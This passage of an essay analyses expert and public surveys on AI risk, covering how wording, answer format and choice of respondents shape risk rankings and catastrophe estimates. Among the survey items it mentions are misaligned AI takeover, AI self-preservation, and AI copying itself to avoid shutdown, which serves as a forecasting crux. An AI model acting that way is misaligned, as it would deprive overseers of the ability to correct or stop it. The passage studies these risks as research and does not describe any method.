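| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The top risk and the fifth differ by only 0.05 points on a 1-to-5 scale, so the order within this table means very little.

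Two dangers can also have the same average score but very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose the experts think that danger A is equally likely to cause harm at level 3 or 4, while danger B is equally likely to cause harm at level 2, 3, 4 or 5. Both average 3.5, but the chance of catastrophe (level 5) is zero for A and 25% for B. Averaging also treats every step on the scale as equal, so the step from minor to substantial harm counts as much as the step from severe to catastrophic, although substantial harm meant up to 99 casualties and catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths.

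The choice between the two columns affects which dangers look important. AI misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, is not among the top five by average severity. But the experts gave it roughly a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than they gave false information.

Saeri and colleagues then asked the experts to suppose that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 7% for competitive dynamics and 9% for misalignment, but was still 12% for environmental harm and 11% for inequality and unemployment. The ranking therefore depends on whether experts are asked which risks are worst or which would remain after sensible precautions. The team kept its description of these efforts short to avoid anchoring people on particular numbers, and it acknowledges that different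 experts may have imagined different policies.

In a separate question, the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, which tied at 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five by severity but not by concern.

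The two rankings differ most strikingly on overreliance and unsafe use, where people trust AI systems too much. This risk ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field especially salient, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. The second explanation seems to fit overreliance well, because a gradual loss of judgment across a population is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

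But part of the gap may exist because different experts answered each question. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, whereas everyone could choose any risk as a top concern. The experts who judged overreliance to be mild may not be the ones who picked it as a concern. The team has published its data, so it should be possible to check this by comparing the two answers only for experts who rated the severity of overreliance.

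The same data could show whether discussion changed anyone's mind, but the study's main text doesn't report how far the ratings moved between rounds. Participants saw charts of the group's answers and other people's written reasons, which might have changed their views. However, the survey software filled in their earlier answers, which made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

How risks are grouped also affects the Delphi ranking. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related, and about 39% of experts would have chosen at least one of them if the two choices were independent. As a single category, they would probably have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks. But that category also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, and merging those two would give about 43% by the same calculation, so either merged category could plausibly come first.

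Definitions of harm also matter. Saeri and colleagues originally planned to count a financial loss of more than $10 billion as catastrophic, but raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot test because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. With the lower threshold, experts would have had to treat some catastrophes as almost certain. They also note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but that these tournaments defined a catastrophe as something like 800 million deaths.

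Wording most clearly affected the ratings of the risk that AI systems might suffer. The severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems, so the team told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about this, not a view of the risk's importance. The team left the risk out of its charts and warned readers not to conclude from the low ratings that experts think the risk is unimportant.

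### Small changes to the same question

All of these comparisons involve differences besides wording. ESPAI provides cleaner evidence because AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions.

Every respondent in 2023 received one of three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment:

| Cause and deadline in the question | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
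|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Respondents gave lower probabilities when the question included a deadline, as they should. But they gave higher probabilities to the loss-of-control question, even though it describes only one way AI advances could cause the disaster and so can't logically be more likely than the disaster from AI advances in general. The gap of four percentage points could be chance, since its standard error is about 2.4 points, but the loss-of-control version also had the higher median in 2022. Naming a specific cause may make the disaster easier to imagine, and so seem more likely.

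The means for the two questions differ, although both medians were 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a 2023 mean of 16.2% for the most general version of the extinction question. The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome in ESPAI's other question was 9%, even though respondents to both questions came from the same sample. One likely reason is that the other question made respondents divide 100 points among five outcomes, so any points they gave to the "extremely bad" outcome had to be taken from the other four.

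People who borrow a survey question often change it slightly, which makes their results harder to compare with the original. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The survey used ESPAI's general question but added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" and replaced free numerical answers with ranges. The mean before the event was 50.5%, 34 points higher than ESPAI's. The paper suggests that the audience's self-selection, the new wording, the ranges and more than two years of AI progress could all have contributed. There is no way to tell how much each contributed, though the audience probably accounts for a large part of the difference.

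In ESPAI, wording has its largest effects on forecast dates. For human-level AI, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It asked the other half for the chance within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group's forecast put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023.

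Forecasts differ even more between two descriptions of what seems to be nearly the same achievement. The 2023 forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116, about 70 years later, for machines that can do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than 60 years in both earlier surveys.

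Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ, but they describe two differences in how they asked. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This second difference looks more important, because someone who has just pictured such a job is likely to give a late date for "all jobs", whereas "every task" is abstract enough that people may picture a typical one.

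Grace and colleagues also estimated dates indirectly. They asked researchers what fraction of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area had made since they began working in it, then extended that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year forecast for tasks than to the 93-year forecast for occupations. This mildly supports the earlier date, although the calculation doesn't account for acceleration and covers each researcher's own area, not all human work.

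These dates could easily change a risk ranking. A respondent thinking about all tasks would expect human-level AI within the thirty years that ESPAI's concern question covered. One thinking about all occupations might not expect it until the next century, and so might rate mass automation and loss of control much lower.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most extreme wording effect comes from a survey of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results of a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of various catastrophes. For comparison, the institute also surveyed several hundred college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

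Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed the same people the known probabilities of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

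The estimate for all causes fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Karger says this is because people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between, say, 2% and 1 in 300,000. He cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and went on to put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

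The institute changed the answer format and the list of examples at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. The examples did affect the answers. When the institute removed the least likely event from the list in a later test, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks they may be badly calibrated or may just be trying to express that the risk is very low. If so, neither 5% nor "1 in 15 million" was a considered estimate.

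This result has obvious implications for ESPAI, whose respondents also answered in percentages. Grace replies to it in AI Impacts' FAQ with several arguments:

- A researcher who really believes in a chance of 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or 50%. It would be strange if these were also attempts to express a minuscule chance, and equally strange if there were many true answers above 10% but few around 5%.
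- As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more reliable.
- People who think about the subject for longer would come across other unlikely events and should then lower their estimates, but ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about it gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

Her point about whole numbers is sensible, but the graduates are a counterexample. Their median answer was 5%, and soon afterwards the same group gave a median of 1 in 15 million. People evidently can write 5% without firmly believing that the chance is anywhere near that high. Her argument about longer thought is stronger, although people who already fear AI are probably more inclined to spend time thinking about it. Her argument about the higher answers seems the strongest, since it's hard to believe that a researcher who writes 50% means "almost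 certainly not".

The graduates were also not AI researchers. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and quantitative training may make their respondents less affected by the wording. In a personal comment below the announcement, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected the same of the tournament's experts and superforecasters. This is plausible, but as of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" format on either group. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the graduates would reduce 5% to well under 1%.

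Psychological research gives a reason to distrust both formats. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as if they had no chance of happening, but give them too much weight once asked about them. A survey about extinction has to ask about it, so its estimates are likely to be somewhat too high unless the format corrects for this.

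How much the answer format changes a risk ranking depends on which risks are being ranked. Among the graduates, the median chance of extinction from AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when they answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in the form "1 in X". Both medians were far lower in the second format, but the ratio between them hardly changed, so a list of only extinction causes might keep much the same order. The order would change in a list that mixes extinction with everyday harms. In Dr Varga's example, extinction has the largest expected harm of her six dangers because she multiplies a 5% chance by a severity of 1,000. If a different answer format had led her to write 1 in 30 million, extinction would have come last.

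## How much depends on which experts are asked

Different groups of experts can give very different answers to the same question. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups to assume that human-level AI existed and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point. The median answer in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* was 90% among people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), but 50% among the most frequently cited AI researchers. Self-selection may explain part of the gap, since people who think AGI is a fantasy have little reason to attend a conference about it.

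More recent surveys rarely ask the same questions, so a gap between two groups can also come from differences in wording. The gap between leaders in AI safety and other AI researchers seems too large to come from wording alone.

### Leaders in AI safety

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

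ESPAI's median was 5%, even when the question set a deadline of 100 years. The summit's question set a somewhat earlier deadline, which should lower the answers, but it covered every cause, not only AI, which should raise them. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One didn't count futures where human preferences still have a major influence, while another put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not be bad.

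Wording can't easily explain the bottom of the range, though. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, whereas 42% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%. The more likely reason is that the organisers invited people who work on existential risk, and few people choose that work if they think the risk is negligible. One critic of the survey thought that the people invited represented only about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

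The attendees also rated whether the community working on existential risk should give various problems more or less of its resources, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). They most wanted to expand work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. This work averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 attendees wanted more resources for it. Work on takeover by misaligned AI, the danger for which AI safety is best known, averaged −0.14, a slight preference for giving it fewer resources.

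This doesn't mean that they consider misaligned AI the smaller danger, because they answered relative to current spending, and misaligned AI presumably gets a large share already. Some may also have treated the total as fixed, so that more money for one problem meant less for another. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less, a difference hidden by the average. When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, fewer than picked advocacy, policy or relations between China and the US.

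### AI researchers and the public

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents named misinformation (75%), privacy (59%) and responsibility (49%) as the most pressing ethical challenges. However, they chose which topics to answer questions about. The published percentages for ethics and safety are consistent with 160 people, about a third of the total, having answered those questions (the exact figure for privacy, 58.75%, is 94 out of 160). Respondents who chose other topics may care less about ethics and safety.

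Misinformation also came first among ESPAI's scenarios and on the London survey's list of harms. It seems to rank high whenever a broad sample of AI researchers chooses from a list.

The AAAI survey differs most from the summit's on whether to slow down. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to want a pause. But opposing a pause doesn't imply wanting speed, since O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of the same respondents put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI.

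Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* is the best comparison between experts and the public. It reports how 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts in the US answered the same questions in the second half of 2024. The experts were drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy, ethics and social science as well as technical research.

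| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

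The public and the experts would rank these dangers differently. The public worries about job loss about as much as bias, while experts worry about it far less than bias. Experts are less worried than the public about some of these dangers, but not all. The widest gap in the table is over whether AI will do good.

Bao, Calice and Brossard found something similar in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), which compared 2,352 AI scientists with members of the public. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their patterns of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 41% of scientists and 21% of the public were "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, while 10% of scientists and 25% of the public were "sceptical". If sceptics see high risks and few benefits, as the name suggests,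 then about half of each group sees high risks (50% of scientists and 47% of the public). The scientists' answers were probably collected before ChatGPT came out, because Bao's 2022 dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, has a chapter with nearly the same title as the paper.

In the London survey, only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate poll. But both groups picked the same three harms most often. Asking about the balance of risks and benefits can therefore make experts look relaxed about dangers they take as seriously as the public does.

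Experts' answers also vary by gender and employer. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US. The overall figure of 56% implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. If only a tenth had been women, as among the people ESPAI invited, the overall figure would have been about 60%, assuming the same split of opinion within each gender. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies. People in industry may know more about their employers' precautions, or may find it uncomfortable to distrust their employers.

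### Whether study causes worry

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

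| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Each of the safety researchers' averages is a multiple of one-seventh, so they are probably based on only seven people. In the full sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

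Field also asked how well participants knew certain AI safety concepts. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Participants who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23) and less likely to think that we can always turn AI off (−0.30). Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

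These correlations account for only about 5% and 9% of the variation in people's answers, though Field calls the link strong. The seven safety researchers could also be responsible for much of it. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, the standard deviation of familiarity was 1.3 points, and familiarity was unrelated to opinion within either group, they would produce a correlation of about −0.17 with the "overstated" statement, most of the reported −0.23.

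Even a solid correlation wouldn't show whether studying AI safety makes people worry or people who already worry choose to study it. Field's survey included an experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random: a summary of fears about AI by Stuart Russell, a warning about technology in general by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that study causes worry, because only 87 people continued past the reading, and a few minutes with one passage is very little study.

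An hour of argument had a clearer effect at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The audience's average estimate rose by 6 percentage points, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand moved further on average:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
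| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

So hearing the arguments can raise newcomers' estimates, at least for one evening, though nobody asked them again a month later. They answered just after hearing a speaker who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, and some may have felt pressure to agree.

Familiarity was not significantly associated with people's estimates before the talk. If studying the subject raises concern permanently, the people who had read the most should have given higher estimates. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the newcomers were probably much more worried than newcomers in general. That could hide a link that exists among people in general.

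A third possibility is that some other belief leads people both to study AI safety and to worry. The safety researchers in Field's survey were more likely than others to think that existing methods can produce AGI, which would give them a reason to do both. But a belief like this doesn't always lead to caution. In the London survey, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to mention existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

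A lottery could separate these explanations. Suppose a long course on AI safety has more applicants than places and picks its students at random. The organisers could ask the students, the rejected applicants and people who never applied for the same estimates before the course and a year after it. If applicants start at 15% and non-applicants at 5%, people who are already more worried are choosing to apply. If the students then rise to 18% while the other two groups stay the same, the course has added 3 points, and the other 10 points of the gap between students and non-applicants existed before it began.

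Following the same people without a lottery would also help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. If some of its members move into safety work, their earlier answers could show whether they were already worried. For now, both explanations are probably partly right, and choice probably accounts for most of the gap between the summit's 25% and ESPAI's 5%. A talk can move newcomers by about 12 points, but people who organise their careers around existential risk are unlikely to have begun with typical views.

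### When the pool changes but nobody's mind does

Changes in the mix of experts can have a large effect on their average estimate. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 AI experts, 980 are general researchers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and 20 are safety specialists who put it at 30%. If 225 more safety specialists who already think 30% join over the next few years, and nobody leaves or changes their estimate, the average rises from 5.5% to 10%.

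| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General researchers (5% each) | 980 | 980 |
| Safety specialists (30% each) | 20 | 245 |
| Specialists' share of the pool | 2% | 20% |
| Mean estimate | 5.5% | 10% |
| Median estimate | 5% | 5% |
| Share who say at least 10% | 2% | 20% |

A newspaper could accurately report that experts' average estimate had nearly doubled, or that the share of experts who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe had grown tenfold. Neither report would be evidence that AI had become more dangerous or that anyone had been persuaded.

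A survey team can check for this by reweighting the second survey to match the first. If the specialists' answers again count for only 2% of the total, the mean returns to 5.5%. This works only if the team asked respondents what they work on, and press reports rarely give that breakdown.

The pool can also change because the second survey went to different people. ESPAI's 5% from 2023 and the summit's 25% from 2026 describe different groups, so comparing them can't show that experts' fear of extinction grew fivefold in under three years.

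The November 2026 report that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI raises the same problem. In 2023, 35% of general researchers preferred slower progress. If that share had stayed the same and 90% of safety specialists favoured a slowdown, a sample containing 27% specialists would show about 50% in favour. A 27% share of specialists would be high for a survey of the whole field but ordinary for one that circulates through safety organisations.

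### Who counts as an expert

Most of these surveys define an expert as someone who publishes or works on AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that policymakers have often deferred to an "AI expert community" made up of overlapping groups of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers. Relying on such experts makes sense for predicting what AI systems will be able to do, but less sense for predicting how those systems will affect elections, jobs or wars.

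Consider the danger that AI-generated propaganda changes the result of an election. For simplicity, it can be split into two parts:

chance of a changed result = chance of a large AI propaganda campaign × chance that such a campaign changes the result

A machine-learning researcher can judge the first part, whether AI makes such a campaign cheap and convincing. The second part depends on how voters respond to propaganda, which political scientists study. To use invented numbers, the researcher might put the first part at 90% and guess 30% for the second, for a combined probability of 27%. If a political scientist who has studied persuasion puts the second part at 2%, the combined probability is 1.8%. The political scientist could be just as wrong about the first part, so the best estimate would use the researcher's number for the first part and the political scientist's for the second.

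Judging the risks to do with weapons and jobs also takes several kinds of expert. A biologist knows which steps in making a pathogen are hard, an intelligence analyst may know who is trying to make one, and an AI researcher knows what help a model can give. In the Pew Research Center survey, 62% of AI experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs over 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. The experts presumably know more than the public about self-driving vehicles, but not necessarily about freight companies, insurers or unions, which will also affect how many drivers keep their jobs.

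Saeri and colleagues took this problem more seriously than most survey teams. They recruited people who work on the harms of AI, including policy advisers and governance specialists, and asked them to rate the severity of only those risks they knew about. But participants judged their own expertise. To qualify, they needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI lab or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria excluded a hospital virologist who had never written about AI, even from rating the danger of AI-assisted pathogens.

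Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that asking only specialists in each risk can also inflate the answers, since people may have chosen their field because it alarmed them. But this doesn't always happen. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked much lower when people who claimed relevant knowledge rated its severity than when all the experts chose their top concerns.

Deciding which experts to ask is hardest for loss of control, because no established profession has experience of it. Field's results on instrumental convergence suggest that most machine-learning researchers have not studied the arguments closely. Safety researchers have, but many took up the work because they were worried, and those in Field's sample knew somewhat less about some standard machine-learning concepts. Superforecasters have the best record of prediction and give much lower estimates than AI risk specialists, but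 their record comes from questions about more familiar events. The headline of a survey of one of these groups should name the group, since "experts" could mean any of the three.

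## What happens when the same people are asked again

Most surveys of AI researchers reach new people each time. Reweighting a later survey to match an earlier one corrects only for differences that the survey team recorded, such as a larger share of safety specialists. It can't correct for an influx of anxious people if nobody measured anxiety the first time. A panel avoids this problem by comparing each person's answer with their own earlier one.

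A panel can also reveal changes that cancel out. Suppose ten of 100 researchers raise their estimate of the chance of disaster from 5% to 20%, and ten others lower theirs from 20% to 5%. Surveys that drew a new sample each time would show roughly the same average before and after, even though a fifth of the researchers had changed their minds. ESPAI's steady 5% median could hide similar changes.

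Panels have drawbacks too, since members drop out and the results show that people changed their answers but not why. Panels of AI experts are also rare. The closest thing to one for ESPAI is the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. Those respondents' combined forecast for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, while researchers contacted for the first time gave answers similar to those from 2016. The returning group was small and its 14-year shift was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that researchers came to expect slower progress, and it concerns the timing of AI rather than its risks.

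### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. An ordinary tournament rewards accuracy, which doesn't work well for a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had pointed out that feedback on such questions comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. So the institute also rewarded persuasion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

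The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction from AI. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every cause of extinction in the tournament, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI.

Four months of discussion hardly narrowed this gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that results on the tournament's short-term questions could not settle which side to believe, because accuracy on them did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

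Some readers blamed the quality of the debate. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant said team discussion decreased over time. Another, Peter McCluskey, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted being unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped.

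### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%.

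Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarized each other's views. They also argued on an online forum. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts on it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is narrower than ESPAI's question, because a large, prosperous population living permanently under AI control wouldn't count.

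| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates did not clearly move in either direction, since their median rose slightly but their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

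Most of the fall in the group's mean from 25% to 20% was probably due to political news rather than the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six who moved down credited the political response to AI, which had been stronger than they expected since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 that March. They went from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, a total of 38 percentage points and about three-quarters of the group's decline. A control group that made the same forecasts without debating anyone would have shown more directly how much of the fall was due to the news.

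Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. At the end, each side could list the other's main arguments in roughly the other's terms. One exception is the concerned side's claim that human survival requires many separate things to go right. The sceptics left this out of their summaries, although their own first argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

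In the comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that the concerned side relies on theory because anyone who predicts a break with history has to, while sceptics can point to the past. Another reader thought this was probably right but still saw the stalemate as evidence against the concerned side. Long theoretical arguments have a poor record, they argued, and one that fails to persuade smart people with a good forecasting record probably isn't strong enough to overcome that. This reply is reasonable, but most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and it's unclear how much that skill helps with forecasting the rest of the century.

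### What each side said would move it

Participants also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. A good crux needs both a reasonable chance of happening and a large effect if it does. The two are linked by a rule of probability:

estimate now = chance of event × estimate if it happens + chance it doesn't × estimate if it doesn't

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance of existential catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28% should that happen, it must fall to about 15.7% if it doesn't, because her current estimate has to equal the weighted average of the two: 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

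The same rule limits how much sceptics can expect to change their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, since that alone would justify an estimate above 0.1%. Sceptics' small expected updates follow from their low starting estimates and aren't necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

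These were among the events that mattered most to one side or the other. Each figure is a separate group median, so the rows don't follow the formula exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
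| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction advance | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theory but said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would sway them. If testers such as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. This was one of the best cruxes, or questions whose answers could bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides from 22.7 to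 about 21.5 percentage points.

Each side also said it would learn a lot if its own peers changed their minds. This is sensible if those peers would only do so after seeing important evidence. But it also means that opinions within a group aren't independent, and that a few respected people could change many others' minds.

Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. For example, whether AI speeds up US economic growth by 2030 made no difference to the median person on either side.

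The disagreement seems to be largely about time. Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would do severe harm, such as halving the population or making people very unhappy. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and the estimates for 2100 alone would badly understate how much the sceptics worried about AI.

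### An audience that moved within an hour

The Harvard event in March 2026 produced a larger change in much less time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, written by the event's speaker and moderator, reports that the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 35 changed their answer, and 29 of those raised it. Their confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had known little about the subject.

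The study shows why researchers should match each person's answers across surveys. Of the 129 people who answered before the event, 40 skipped the second survey, and 24 of the 113 who answered afterwards had skipped the first. If worried people had been more likely to stay until the end, comparing the two totals would have exaggerated the effect of the talk.

In the institute's project, 15 of the 22 forecasters changed their estimates for reasons other than a typing error, a larger share than in the audience. The comparison is rough because the audience chose among seven broad ranges, which would have hidden small revisions. The biggest difference was in the direction of the changes. The audience moved mostly one way after hearing mainly one side's case, while the sceptics heard months of argument and split almost evenly.

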